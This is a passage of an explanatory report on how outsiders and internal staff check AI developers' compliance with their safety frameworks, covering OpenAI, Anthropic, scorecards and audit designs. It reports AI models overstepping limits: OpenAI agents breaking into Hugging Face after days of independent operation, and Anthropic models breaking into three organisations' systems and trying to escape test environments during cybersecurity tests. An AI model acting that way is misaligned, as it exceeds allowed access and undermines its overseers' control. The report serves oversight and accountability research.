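OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it relied on the absence of evidence, even though its tests were weaker. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards.

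The release date of 5 February is of limited use because the disputed duty applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, which may have begun well before then. OpenAI confirmed that its staff used the model and that monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through "standard scaffolds", meaning the usual software around the model. Outsiders would still need to know when internal use became large-scale.

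| Question | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High in cybersecurity? | System card | Settled: yes |
| Does the safeguards column make autonomy a condition? | Framework, April 2025 | Settled: no, the condition appears only in the risk column |
| Had OpenAI clarified the framework before the release? | System card, which promises clearer wording in future versions | Settled: no |
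| Was its monitoring adequate for a report on internal risks? | OpenAI's own admission | Settled: no |
| What did OpenAI mean when it wrote the table? | Only its statement of February 2026 | Open; drafts or Safety Advisory Group records from 2025 might settle it |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Substitute tests and mixed outside results | Open |
| When did internal use become large-scale? | Confirmation that staff used the model, without dates or numbers | Open |
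| Did other protections make up for the weak monitoring? | Partial descriptions | Open |

If the safeguards column is read literally, OpenAI probably did not comply, unless it had protections it did not describe. If the duty was conditional on autonomy, it did not apply, provided OpenAI was right about the model's abilities. Whether OpenAI broke California's law SB 53 is a separate question, partly because OpenAI now designates the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under that law.

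The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to satisfy OpenAI's own condition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). This is a reasonable question about the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, but the break-in can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier.

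Several experts also told Nolan that the July models appeared to have reached Critical, the level that triggers OpenAI's duty to halt development. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. One break-in is weak evidence of the first ability, and Johnston himself noted that the flaws may not have been severe enough. It bears more directly on the second, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the attack was novel and the target hardened. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

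### What the scorecards measure

Several groups use the public record to compare many companies. The groups measure different things, and none measures compliance, though people often present their scores as rankings of how safe or trustworthy the companies are.

The most detailed study of framework texts is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks, the same number that METR counted, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores so that others could check their judgement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

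On oversight, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. These scores cover only written commitments, so a company with an excellent audit team that its framework never mentions could still get 0%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality.

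The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They used public material and a survey that companies could choose to answer. Five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, the overall scores were:

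| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The index grades companies on their promises, disclosures and some evidence of conduct, such as current harms. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that publishes more has more chances to earn a good grade. The survey answers are self-reported. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex, though her grades may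 still be fair.

The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause, and called this "moving goalposts". Their criticism concerns the promises themselves, because a company that withdraws a pledge before its trigger occurs has not broken it. Gallagher recounts that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by pointing to competitors who were "blazing ahead".

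A third project covers the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023, including commitments to test models for security and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight of these commitments, based only on behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies got 0%. Those eleven had disclosed nothing that earned credit, but some may have had strong security that they preferred not to describe to potential thieves. A high score would not prove that a company's security worked, either.

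### Where public checks go wrong

A developer's failure to publish evaluations does not by itself show that it broke its safety framework. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

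The suspicion is reasonable, and Google's two answers are hard to reconcile without more detail. But the commitment Gallagher quotes is to carry out evaluations, and Google met it if it ran them, even if it kept the results private. A company's failure to publish proves a breach only if the company promised to publish, as the Seoul signatories did.

It is also a mistake to treat a published claim as proof. Google's assurance that its evaluations confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch establishes only what Google claims, and the same is true of OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a costly slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls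 as a result. Outsiders can give more weight to claims that hurt the company making them, such as OpenAI's admission about its monitoring, than to claims that support a model's release.

Counting known breaches can also make the companies that disclose most look worse. The Midas Project's case against OpenAI would have been much weaker without the company's frank comments on its wording and monitoring. DeepSeek and Mistral had no breaches to count because they were not among the twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025.

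Suppose two companies each have 40 requirements. The first publishes enough for outsiders to check 30, and they find 3 breaches. The second publishes enough for them to check 5, and they find none. A ranking by known breaches would put the second company ahead, even though its true total could be anywhere from 0 to 35 and the first company's from 3 to 13. Outsiders who publish these ranges along with the counts give the second company a reason to disclose more.

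## Internal compliance staff and self-reported lapses

Outsiders learned only from OpenAI's own admission that its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex was too weak. Such admissions depend on people inside the company noticing that staff missed a requirement, investigating, and deciding to tell the public. Anthropic describes this internal work in more detail than most developers do.

### How Anthropic checks itself

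Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework gives the Responsible Scaling Officer six duties: proposing changes to the policy, approving decisions about models, checking major contracts against the policy, overseeing its implementation and resources, handling reports of possible noncompliance, and deciding how to interpret the text. Some of these duties conflict, since a report of noncompliance may concern a release that the officer approved.

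Two Anthropic co-founders have served as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, names Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, as successor to Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. A co-founder can probably delay a release where a junior compliance officer could not, but he also helps to lead the work he is judging.

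Staff who think the company has broken its framework can report it, with or without giving their names. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework provided for anonymous reports to the officer, and Anthropic first published its detailed rules in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such rules, explains how they worked. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, to the officer, who was then Kaplan. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. The rules covered only breaches of the safety framework, and Anthropic had separate, unpublished policies for lawbreaking and other misconduct.

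Anthropic wrote the rules for employees and board members. The rules seemed to cover research partners and evaluators too, but AIWI could not determine how far they extended to these groups or to the wider workforce.

Anthropic gave its staff a new version of its policy for reporting violations in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. Anthropic lists three changes: more channels for reports, a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations, and edits to match version 3.0 of its safety framework. The informal route may get the most use, because an employee who sees only part of a decision often can't tell whether it broke a rule and may not want to start a formal investigation to find out. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to another executive in December, but version 3.4 of the framework requires that at least one board member receive them. Anyone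 checking how Anthropic handled a report from early March 2026 would need the internal copy, because the public one was out of date.

Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so managers can't keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and "may" tell the public. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from Anthropic's silence that nobody has made a serious report.

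Anthropic promises to protect people who report problems against retaliation, and not to use contracts that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures that show why such promises matter. People who had first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021 but 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures cover different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that internal reporters run the greater risk. Anonymity helps only if the details of the complaint don't identify the reporter, which may be hard to ensure in a small team.

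Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system, according to AIWI. It had given METR some information about how the system was used, but by December 2025 it had not committed to publishing this information regularly. AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how often retaliation occurs. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff trust the system.

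The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a limited role in handling noncompliance. The framework requires quarterly updates to the board on noncompliance reports, but none to the Trust. The Trust's powers mainly concern risk reports. Anthropic must brief it regularly, consult it on changes to the framework, and get its approval for the choice of external reviewers. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an external review of a risk report. It can block a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk relatively small, in which case both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

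### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group both advises on releases and oversees adherence to the framework. This creates much the same conflict of roles as at Anthropic, though in a committee rather than a single officer. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review release decisions and ask for reports. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that this committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns, which on paper is a stronger power over releases than Anthropic gives its Trust. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, more than a year before Anthropic, though AIWI notes that it did so after scandals.

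Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its February 2025 framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council are to approve the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, and that council is to review periodically how the company implements the framework. When AIWI surveyed the field in December 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies or nothing at all.

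Outsiders can identify the responsible person at few companies. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described a dedicated risk executive in detail. The frameworks from G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, and the other eight mentioned no such role.

### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its framework in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic found four lapses and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

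| Lapse | What followed |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days late | Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without a formal policy update, which one reading of the policy required | Anthropic removed the ambiguity and said it would clarify such points earlier in future |
| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts | Anthropic began tracking these gaps systematically |
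| Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin | Anthropic replaced the margin with a more general requirement |

The missing techniques were arguably the most serious of the four, because weak tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic's internal report on the model's capabilities had recorded the problem, so staff knew about it before the review.

Anthropic responded to two of the lapses by relaxing the rule, because the deadline encouraged rushed tests and nobody could predict safety margins with confidence. But a company that loosens a rule after breaking it will have a better compliance record the next year even if its staff do the same work. Anthropic also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, which suggests that the review could have missed other lapses.

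In its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic admitted to a doubt rather than a lapse. Its framework then had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

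The August 2026 risk report disclosed a much bigger failure. The classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could stop even low-skilled attackers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both logging and blocking, so nothing reached a reviewer.

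Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clear misuse, only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. The result for the 62 is reassuring because staff read all of them, but the sample of 30 is weaker evidence. If the sample came from the 378 flagged tests, there would be a one in twenty chance of it containing no concerning tests even if 34 of the 378 were concerning. The value of the review also depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

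The gap probably also broke the framework. Since version 2.0, it had allowed Anthropic to replace the standard safeguards with access controls and monitoring when models were used internally, for safety testing or by sufficiently trusted users. The contractors were weakly vetted and their traffic was unmonitored, so this exception would not have covered them. Anthropic could argue that feedback work was not a deployment covered by the rules. But it later admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", which suggests that it overlooked the platforms rather than deciding they were exempt.

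Anthropic corrected the February report, raising its rating of the risk its models posed at the time from very low to low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and places it in the category of known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic noticed the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to the models, and had used models outside their assigned work. The flaw remained open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the contractors could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

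Outside information also led Anthropic to discover that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted its own investigation in July. The company paused the tests and built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. The break-ins were safety failures, but they did not necessarily violate Anthropic's safety framework.

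Anthropic's scheduled review in 2024 found only small, procedural lapses. Anthropic became aware of two of the three more serious failures of 2026 because of someone outside the company. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that Anthropic's internal checks would find most serious failures without outside help.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether their colleagues follow the company's rules. In a well-designed system they report to the board, which hires and fires their chief, so the managers they check can't punish them for reporting problems. They take no part in writing the rules or approving releases, unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

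Without internal auditors, a board mostly knows what executives tell it. Auditors could check records throughout the year without the company having to show an outsider its most sensitive files. For example, they might have compared the accounts that bypassed the biological classifiers with the list of people Anthropic had approved for exemptions. That comparison could have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms within weeks, because it does not depend on the logs that the setting had switched off.

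Internal auditors work for the company and may own shares in it. Their reports are usually private, so they can reassure the board but not the public. Auditors would also need enough technical knowledge to challenge the researchers, and people with that knowledge may prefer to do research.

Frameworks rarely provide for internal audit, and most of those that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on it. Of the four areas they studied, governance had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median company scored 20% on governance, while a company that combined its competitors' best practices would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers could copy existing governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

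Anthropic commits to "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it implements its policy. It does not specify who carries out the review, how often, or whether the reviewers report to the board. A review by the Responsible Scaling Officer's own staff would be a useful management check but not an internal audit.

### What a self-report proves

A company's admission of a lapse is probably true, and it shows that the staff can notice at least one kind of failure and that somebody was willing to publish it. The company's claim that the lapse was minor deserves less trust, since the company is judging itself. The admission is also poor evidence of how many other lapses there were. Anthropic conceded that finding its classifier gap made other undiscovered problems of the same kind more likely.

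Suppose company A reports four minor lapses in a year and company B reports none. The number that reaches the public is the number of lapses, multiplied by the share that staff notice, multiplied by the share of those that the company publishes. Very different companies can produce the same result:

| | Actual lapses | Noticed | Published, of those noticed | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if careful | 5 | 80% | 100% | 4 |
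| A, if careless | 40 | 10% | 100% | 4 |
| B, if careful | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| B, if careless | 40 | 10% | 0% | 0 |

Company A could be better or worse than company B, and the public totals don't reveal which. How much B's silence counts in its favour depends on whether it would have published a lapse. Suppose a reader believes that one company in five has no lapses and that each of the others has ten. If every lapse has a 10% chance of becoming public, all ten will stay hidden with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. After a year without reports, the probability that the company has no lapses is

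0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35) ≈ 0.42

The company's silence about lapses has roughly doubled the reader's confidence, from 20% to 42%. But if the company never publishes its lapses, it would be silent either way, and the reader's confidence should stay at 20%.

Supporters of self-disclosure see it as a sign that a company's checks work. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls the August report a "moderately positive update", provided Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it". He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those reported, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. GovAI also came to see the risk reports as a real gain in transparency, partly because no other developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

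Critics reply that the company still chooses which faults the public sees. GovAI objects that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The August report contains some evidence for this. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of its Claude models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions. The review called the section it examined largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that the review ranked among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but the incident remained redacted. A review by the developer's own model is only weakly independent, though this one drew on internal records that outsiders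 rarely see.

The August report is better evidence of candor than the 2024 list. A sincere company with small problems would publish a list like the 2024 one, but so would a company that wanted to look candid without doing itself much harm. The August report is harder to explain as selective disclosure, because it forced Anthropic to withdraw a rating it had published six months earlier. It doesn't rule out worse failures that Anthropic withheld or never found. An external review might have found some of these, but according to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked for one.

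Fines may also make companies less willing to admit breaches. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This gives companies a reason to call a breach an ambiguity instead of admitting it.

Readers could learn more from a self-report if the company also disclosed how hard it had looked for lapses. After the break-ins, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

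## Designing a third-party compliance review

An outside reviewer can look for lapses that a company missed or did not disclose, but what the reviewer finds depends on terms that the company largely sets. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., May 2025) divides these terms into six choices and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each. Companies can mix versions across the six choices.

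| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | A Big Four firm and an evaluator | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | Also internal reports, approval records and staff interviews | Also everyday messages, system logs and access to models |
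| Method | Grade each promise as written | Check a short list of controls for the main promises | Check a detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately with governments, industry bodies and business customers | Publish the summary and share detailed results privately with the same groups |
| Response to noncompliance | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
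| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

### What speaks for each choice

The Big Four appear in all three versions because they have long experience of compliance work, know how to protect secrets, and have a reputation to lose. But Homewood and colleagues rate the firms' knowledge of frontier AI as low. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and in many countries legal privilege would protect what they found, though it could also keep the findings from the public. A mixed team covers more of the necessary skills but can make it unclear who is responsible for the verdict. A lead firm could avoid this by hiring the others as subcontractors.

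An evaluator with no ties to the developer may be hard to find. Homewood and colleagues advise against hiring a reviewer that also sells the developer other services, including model evaluations, but the evaluators who know a developer's models best have often worked with that developer. METR, for example, is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and tokens, the units used to measure model usage.

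Giving the reviewer more information makes the verdict more reliable but increases the damage a leak could do. Organisation charts and board minutes mostly show that a control exists, while approval emails and internal reports can help show whether it worked. Staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows one task from start to finish, can reveal undocumented habits. Reading everyday messages may be of limited use, because staff who expect it may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

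A reviewer can grade a company's promises as written. This is cheap and lets the public compare the grades with the framework, but the reviewer has to interpret vague wording. Alternatively, each promise can be translated into controls, and the reviewer checks whether each one is in place. If a company promises that its safety argument for a model will stay accurate after release, the controls might be two named staff members who monitor it, a system for sorting user feedback, and a quarterly review of the threats. But the company, or a firm it hires, normally writes the controls, and could write ones the company already meets.

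Reviewers could also grade the maturity of a company's processes on a five-step scale. For a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds, the lowest step is little or no forecasting, and the highest is forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues think this goes beyond a compliance review, since only one of the steps corresponds to compliance.

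Keeping the results private may make staff more candid. Reviews by WANO, the nuclear industry's association of plant operators, are confidential, although a plant can disclose that one took place. But the public learns almost nothing from an announcement that a review took place, and the company faces little pressure to fix what the reviewer found.

A company should decide before the review which findings would delay a release, because knowing the cost of a delay could influence its decision afterwards. Even in stricter reviews, the company can still choose to act only on the findings it agrees with.

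If companies choose when to hold a review, they can pick a time when their compliance looks good. A fixed yearly date prevents this, but employees tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit and may relax afterwards. Tying reviews to major releases or incidents would make staff most careful when the risk was highest. Companies would probably resist this for fear of delaying a launch.

The choices also depend on one another. An evaluator adds little if the company shows it only organisation charts, and a list of controls is of little use if nobody can see the records. Homewood and colleagues believe leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in a first review. The minimalist version, though, could barely test compliance, because it provides almost no evidence of what staff did. If a company can improve only one of the six choices, it should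 give the reviewer more information.

### How deep an audit goes

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader kind of check called a frontier AI audit, in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep, secure access to non-public information. The standards include the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its safety framework and still criticise it for falling behind its competitors.

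Audits of this kind would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and models that it never releases. They would consider misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage and colleagues want this scope because an auditor's findings about one product may not hold for the whole company. The main product may be well protected while an internal tool with wider permissions is not, or staff may loosen a filter a week after the auditor tested it. For example, a reviewer who tested only Anthropic's public product could have found its biological classifiers working while they were off on the contractor platforms.

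The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without its filters; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, decisions and incidents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
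| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the full internals of all models, training data, relevant internal messages, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, and sites at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, read the documents they receive and interview a few people. They might report that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They can spot a glaring mismatch between a company's policy and its paperwork, but they cannot tell whether staff do what the paperwork describes. Under some professional standards, this would not count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 reviews.

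AAL-2 is the lowest level well suited to a compliance review, because the auditors rely mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare release checklists and decision records with what staff tell them, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This evidence could let them confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They could still miss a secret training run, because they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deliberately deceiving them.

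At AAL-3 the auditors stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. With good records of computing use, they could state that there had been no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Their funding has to come from someone other than the company. The company might still fool the auditors by tampering with the monitoring systems they rely on.

AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be determined to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. One use Brundage and colleagues have in mind is a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, which neither country would accept on trust.

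"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of 2026. It said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. A minimum of AAL-1 would improve on self-assessment but leave the question of compliance mostly open at any developer that went no further.

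### Repeating a developer's tests or running new ones

Many framework requirements concern testing, and outsiders can check a developer's tests either by examining them or by testing the model with their own methods. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the first approach "confirmation" and the second "robustness". The report does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance, but the distinction is useful for both.

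Assessors can check a developer's safety claims in three ways. They can rerun the developer's tests, which is most useful when a result falls just short of a threshold. They can review the method, for example by asking whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only familiarity with microbiology. Or they can examine the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. This last approach relies on documents, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these describe the intended design, which may differ from actual practice.

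Independent tests are better at finding dangers the developer never thought of. Assessors may choose their own tasks or try to break through the safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum also describes a third use of outsiders, adding expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. That may improve the tests but does not independently check them.

Confirmation is usually the better tool for checking compliance. Suppose a developer reports that its model is just below the threshold for biological weapons, but an independent test puts the model above it. The developer may still have complied if the framework let it choose its own test. The independent result is alarming for safety, and it is also a reason to check whether staff tried as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the framework required. That check requires the developer's records.

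Outside evaluators also need contracts that protect their independence. Most currently work under confidential agreements negotiated separately with each developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body set up to raise the standard of outside evaluations, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, these require evaluators to be independent and to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their pay must not depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their methods and decide what counts as success or failure. They must also disclose who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. Readers can then give less weight to a conclusion if, for example, the evaluator had only three weeks and saw no internal documents.

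Governments are working on similar guidance. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls it the network's first and expects it to make evaluations easier to compare. This document and AEF-1 are both aimed at evaluators, so a compliance reviewer would need a contract that also covers company records and staff.

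### An illustrative review of one year

The developer, records and findings in this example are fictional. The developer's framework contains 34 requirements, and the review covers 1 January to 31 December 2027. The company revised the framework on 1 July, so the reviewers apply the old version to the first half of the year and the new one to the second. The review includes every model the company trained or used internally, including those it did not release. It excludes the adequacy of the framework and the security of the model weights, which another team examines.

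The reviewers sign the contract in December 2026, early enough to ask the company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. They visit in July 2027 and again the following January. For each requirement they ask for the company's own record and for a second source that the responsible team does not control. Five of the 34 are:

| Requirement | Company's record | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model at least every six months | Dated test reports | Usage records from the computing clusters, to find models that nobody tested |
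| Approve each exemption from the biological classifiers | Log of approvals | List of all accounts whose traffic bypasses the classifiers |
| Give the chief executive staff feedback before a risk report is approved | The feedback file and the dated approval | Interviews with staff who gave feedback; the executive's messages |
| Investigate every noncompliance report and tell the board | Case files and board minutes | Number of reports held by the outside reporting service |
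| Publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly greater risk | The dated finding and the published analysis | Earlier messages and meeting notes about the same risk |

An accounting firm leads the review and signs the report. Its partner spends 15 days on the work and two of its auditors spend 50 days each. Two people from an evaluation organisation spend 30 days each on the test records, a security specialist spends 15 days on the logs, and a lawyer spends 10 on interviews. That adds up to 200 days. At an average of $5,000 a day the bill would be $1 million, in line with the estimate for AAL-2. The public summary might read:

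> We examined whether the company did what its safety framework required between 1 January and 31 December 2027. We did not assess whether the framework is adequate or whether the company's models are safe. Of 34 requirements, the company met 24 and missed 2, and 5 never applied. We could not determine whether it met the other 3, because the wording of two allowed more than one reading and, for the third, the company refused us access to the chief executive's messages. The company missed its requirement to approve every exemption from its biological classifiers, as 9 of 620 exempt accounts had no approval. It also finished one round of tests 16 days late. We give reasonable assurance on 20 of the 24 requirements it met and limited assurance on the other 4, for which our evidence came mainly from interviews. Our findings do not apply to models or safeguards that the company introduced after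 31 December 2027.

A press release could truthfully claim that the company met 92% of the applicable requirements on which the reviewers could reach a finding (24 of 26). But that figure gives a late test the same weight as nine unapproved accounts with unfiltered access to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. To prevent such summaries, the contract should let the reviewers write the public version. Brundage and colleagues would let the company write it if the auditor attests that it is fair. They would also be stricter about the chief executive's messages, because they think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

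Under the contract, the company can't release another model until it has approved or closed the nine accounts and the reviewers have rechecked the list, because it agreed in advance that biological safeguards were a key area. The late test does not delay the release.

### Objections and replies

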